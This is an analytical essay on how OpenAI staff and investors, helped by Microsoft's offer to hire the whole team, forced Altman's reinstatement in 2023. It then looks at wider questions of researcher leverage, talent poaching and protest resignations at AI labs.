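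Thrive and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. Some considered writing down their stakes to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money and seemed designed to pressure the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, joined the effort, though he later denied demanding Altman's return.

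Microsoft was also preparing an alternative, a new subsidiary for the OpenAI team. On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the company had drawn up the papers and could file them on Monday morning. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would need roughly $25 billion to match the team's pay and the stock they had not yet earned. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. For about 770 employees, these estimates average $32 million to $38 million each.

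The directors still refused. On Sunday, Murati told one of them that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had warned about the dangers of AI. In a memo to staff, the directors called Altman's removal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. According to Fried and Reiter, one director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission".

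Later that night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever was still a director.

On Tuesday the remaining directors negotiated over who would succeed them, while Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible candidates. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board a few months later. Altman finally proposed the technology executive Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was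 "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him, according to GeekWire. That night OpenAI announced the new board and Altman's return as chief executive, though he did not yet rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Much of this detail comes from emails and text messages that Musk's lawyers chose for his lawsuit, so it probably overstates Microsoft's influence. After the verdict, Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)).

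### What Microsoft's offer changed

Microsoft gave OpenAI's staff an alternative employer, although many of them did not want to work there. Employees considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and some used the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays interviews by Business Insider. A threat to leave can work even if nobody wants to leave, as long as leaving would be better than giving in.

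Suppose an employee expects her stock to be worth $10 million if Altman returns and the share sale goes ahead, and $2 million if he stays away. If she resigns without an offer in hand, she forfeits the stock and later gets a new job with a $1 million signing bonus. The board can guess that she would rather stay, so her threat to resign is weak. Now suppose Microsoft offers her a package worth $8 million to her, after allowing for how little she wants to work there. She would still prefer Altman's return, but resigning is now much better for her than working for Shear, so the board has to take her threat seriously.

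Her decision also depends on her colleagues', because every resignation makes OpenAI's stock worth less to those who stay. Someone who would have ignored ten departures may leave after three hundred. The letter let each employee see how many others were ready to go.

The directors presumably expected some resignations. If the staff had scattered among Google, Anthropic and a dozen start-ups, OpenAI might have collapsed, but its most advanced work would also have slowed. A director who thought Altman was rushing dangerous technology could have accepted that outcome. But Microsoft proposed to keep the team together, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The same people could have continued much the same work at a company with no duty to put safety before profit.

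Toner's testimony supports this explanation. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about the best way to pursue the nonprofit's mission, Luciano-Adams reports. She also said the offer made the staff's threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his return. Although Toner has some reason to emphasise the pressure she was under, as a director who gave in, her account fits the order of events, because the board held firm until Microsoft made its offer.

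OpenAI's staff could probably have ruined the company without Microsoft, since the first researchers resigned before Microsoft had offered them anything. Salesforce, a business software company, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who left, and other labs would have hired many of them. But few companies could have spent $25 billion on the whole team and given it enough computers to continue its work, and no other company had Microsoft's licence. Without an offer like Microsoft's, the directors might have let the staff leave rather than reinstate Altman, and he would have needed months to raise money for a new lab.

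### Investors, staff and the stock they shared

The investors got most of what they wanted, but their pressure alone was not enough. Microsoft had a veto over certain major decisions, such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, but not over who ran the company. The board resisted Microsoft, Thrive and other investors for three days. There is no evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's access to computing power, although Altman had told an interviewer that year that losing it would paralyse the company's work.

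Nadella also did not need Altman to return to OpenAI. He said that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). He feared that the researchers would go elsewhere. At the trial, he said that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting another company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports. Microsoft evidently thought the team was hard to replace, since it was prepared to spend $25 billion to keep it away from competitors.

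The choice of the new board is further evidence of the investors' power. Microsoft objected to two candidates, and neither joined. Nadella testified that Altman had asked for his views and that the old board, which formally appointed its successors, could have ignored them. It could have, but the directors were trying to stop the company from falling apart, and Microsoft was ready to hire everyone in it. Nadella said he had mostly proposed business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors' lack of safety experience worried her. But Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith's doubts did not keep Summers off the board, and a week later OpenAI planned to give neither Microsoft nor its other investors a seat, according to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the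 company’s rivals*. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, had called the new board a "first essential step" towards better governance.

The episode is good evidence that a lab's workforce can defeat its board, but weak evidence about whether the people who know most about AI get their way, because there were experts on both sides. A report by Sutskever, the company's most eminent researcher, helped persuade the other directors to dismiss Altman. Sutskever then gave way to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom were not researchers. Asked why he had changed his mind, he said he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

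Staff and investors may have acted together because both owned a share of OpenAI's future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes this argument by adapting a theory of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Their theory explains why listed companies tend to give up their social aims, a process they call amoral drift. A bidder may offer a high price for a clean company because he can make more money by letting it pollute. A shareholder with one vote in a million may hate pollution, but his decision will almost certainly not affect the result, so he sells. If enough others do the same, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this will make the company dirtier themselves to discourage a bid.

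OpenAI had no crowd of small shareholders, and its directors did not answer to investors. The chapter argues that the board had protected the mission from shareholders' votes but overlooked the power of researchers and suppliers to leave. A young lab needs scarce researchers and computers that it cannot pay for in cash, so it gives the people and companies that supply them a claim on its future profits. The chapter calls these suppliers "superstakeholders". They can bring the company to a halt by leaving, whereas an unhappy shareholder can only sell her shares.

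The share sale fits this argument well. Investors pressed ahead with it on the assumption that Altman would return, so employees who wanted to sell their stock had a financial reason to want him back. The sale was back on track as soon as he was reinstated, according to Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but $80 billion is 2.8 times $29 billion, which makes the increase 176%.)

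OpenAI had also begun to adjust its goals to suit its investors before the crisis. According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people mentioned most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see that figure before it would invest again.

But stock does not explain everyone's behaviour. In April 2025, twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, supported Musk's lawsuit with a court filing. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because OpenAI stock made up a large part of his savings. Twelve people out of a much larger group of former staff do not refute the chapter's argument about what most employees will do, but they show that some researchers put the mission ahead of their stock even when the cost is high.

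The employees who signed the letter had other motives too. Many liked Altman, did not want to lose their colleagues, and did not understand why the board had dismissed him, which the directors barely explained. Comparing employees who had a lot of stock with those who had very little would help to separate the effect of money from that of loyalty, but nobody has published such a comparison. The chapter presents its account of the five days as speculation. Its argument explains why staff and investors would tend to take the same side better than it explains why more than 90% of the staff signed within a day.

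### Better offers

Recruiters have since offered some researchers very large sums to leave their employers. When Mark Zuckerberg was building Meta's new lab in the summer of 2025, Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. According to *The New York Times*, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million after Zuckerberg met him.

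OpenAI lost several researchers to Meta and raised the pay of others to keep them. There is no sign that it changed what it built or how it tested its models, and nobody seems to have asked it to. A rival's offer gives researchers leverage, but most use it to ask for money, computers or a better job. Shengjia Zhao apparently got a better job this way. The *Financial Times* reported that within days of joining Meta he threatened to return to OpenAI, and that Zuckerberg named him chief scientist soon afterwards.

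Some start-ups have lost their leaders all at once in deals with larger companies. When Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders, it paid the start-up about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and the money let Inflection repay its investors. In 2024, several US senators objected that such deals let large companies absorb competitors without formally buying them. In July 2025, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, and to hire its chief executive and a few dozen colleagues. Google did not hire most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company three days later.

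These deals give a few people great power to leave and their colleagues almost none. Windsurf's remaining staff still had their jobs, but they had much less bargaining power after the people who had made the company valuable left. The OpenAI letter worked differently because Microsoft's offer covered everyone. If Microsoft had wanted only the fifty best researchers, the other 720 employees would have had good reason to urge them to stay, and perhaps to side with the board.

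Murati's own company shows that board votes cannot keep a team together. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. According to The Information, she could outvote all the other directors combined. In January 2026, two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with another early researcher, Sam Schoenholz, and more staff followed. Fried and Reiter cite a *Fortune* article that called this a wave of defections. Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and OpenAI announced his return within about an hour. The two companies gave different accounts of why he left.

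Murati was not outvoted and kept control of her company, but she lost people whom investors had backed with billions of dollars. This put her in roughly the position that OpenAI's directors had feared in 2023. Zoph and the others could leave because a richer lab wanted them. That lab had its own owners and managers, so they gained a new employer rather than independence.

### Leaving in protest

People who resign over a lab's conduct usually have less effect than those who threaten to resign together. Two exceptions involved companies that had little money to lose by giving way. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract, which by her account was worth only $9 million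 at the time. In 2024 OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' stock after Daniel Kokotajlo and others made the terms public. Keeping the threat would have brought OpenAI more bad publicity and very little money.

| Who left or threatened to | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | No work on Project Maven | Google let the contract end, but dropped its pledge against AI weapons in 2025 |
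| Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2020–21 | More emphasis on safety | They founded Anthropic, and OpenAI continued to commercialise |
| More than 700 OpenAI staff, 2023 | Altman back and the board out | Altman returned, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Freedom to criticise OpenAI | OpenAI released former staff from most of its restrictions |
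| Jan Leike, 2024 | More compute for safety research | OpenAI closed his team |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | Limits on military use of Google's models | Google did not adopt them |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | More responsible conduct by the labs | Public attention, but no known change at Anthropic |
| David Robinson, 2026 | More time between launches | OpenAI defended its practices |

Amodei's departure had the largest effect on the industry, though perhaps not the one he intended. It led to the creation of Anthropic, a lab that puts more emphasis on safety but also competes with OpenAI. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard Anthropic was building its own chatbot.

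Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than most. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Coxon therefore helped make public the views of people who had stayed. But Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later, and investors paid more than the price it had first suggested.

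Coxon and Robinson had less leverage than the OpenAI staff because they had already resigned and had nothing more to withhold. The people who signed the 2023 letter had not left yet, and they named something the board could do to keep them. One researcher is also easier to replace than 700 employees, especially if her job was to find problems that delay products.

In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". If enough of them did, the labs would lose some of their best researchers and find it harder to reassure the public. Staff who stay may also help a lab look more careful than it is. Hirschman's argument suggests that their leaving could instead make a lab less careful. If 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would object to a dangerous launch and all 50 leave,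 the lab loses only 5% of its researchers, but nobody who would have objected remains, and the launch probably goes ahead with less testing.

Which effect is larger depends on whether the people who leave are essential to building the next model and whether others join them. Losing a hundred researchers who ran the training of a leading model could stop a lab for months, while losing a hundred who only test finished models could make it less safe without slowing it much. Researchers who jointly threatened to leave unless the lab met a specific demand, such as an independent check before each launch, would keep their influence inside the lab if managers agreed. No group of safety staff is publicly known to have tried this on the scale of the OpenAI letter.

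### What could weaken the threat

A researcher who leaves to start a lab needs someone else's money. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, says it will not sell a product before it has built a safe superintelligence. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, which shows how much freedom they will give a famous researcher. But the company rents Google's chips and had raised about $3 billion by then, much less than a leading lab spends on compute in a year. If it wants to train models at OpenAI's scale, it will have to raise more money, and investors may then ask for a product.

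People who start a lab, as DeepMind's founders did, have the most bargaining power before they take outside money. Anthropic's co-founders used that power when they left OpenAI to start their own lab, and they now control half the votes in a company they could not have funded themselves. Most researchers who leave a lab join an existing one, where they get negligible voting power. They also depend on other labs being willing to hire them, so if investors lose interest in AI and several labs cut spending at once, a threat to leave will worry managers much less.

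AI itself may make researchers easier to replace. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that public models could succeed half the time on some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. If 700 employees had left OpenAI in 2023, the board would have had hardly anyone who could use its computers. An owner whose models can write the code and run the experiments might continue with a much smaller team.

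That does not make every researcher dispensable. METR's longest tasks have answers that a computer can check, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems are worth a billion dollars of compute before anyone knows the answer. As models take over more of the routine work, the few people who make those choices could become harder to replace, while everyone else loses bargaining power. A lab would then have less to fear from a mass walkout like the one threatened at OpenAI, but losing even five of its research leaders might do more damage than it would now. Those five could also achieve more on their own than a small team could in 2023, if somebody rented them the computers.
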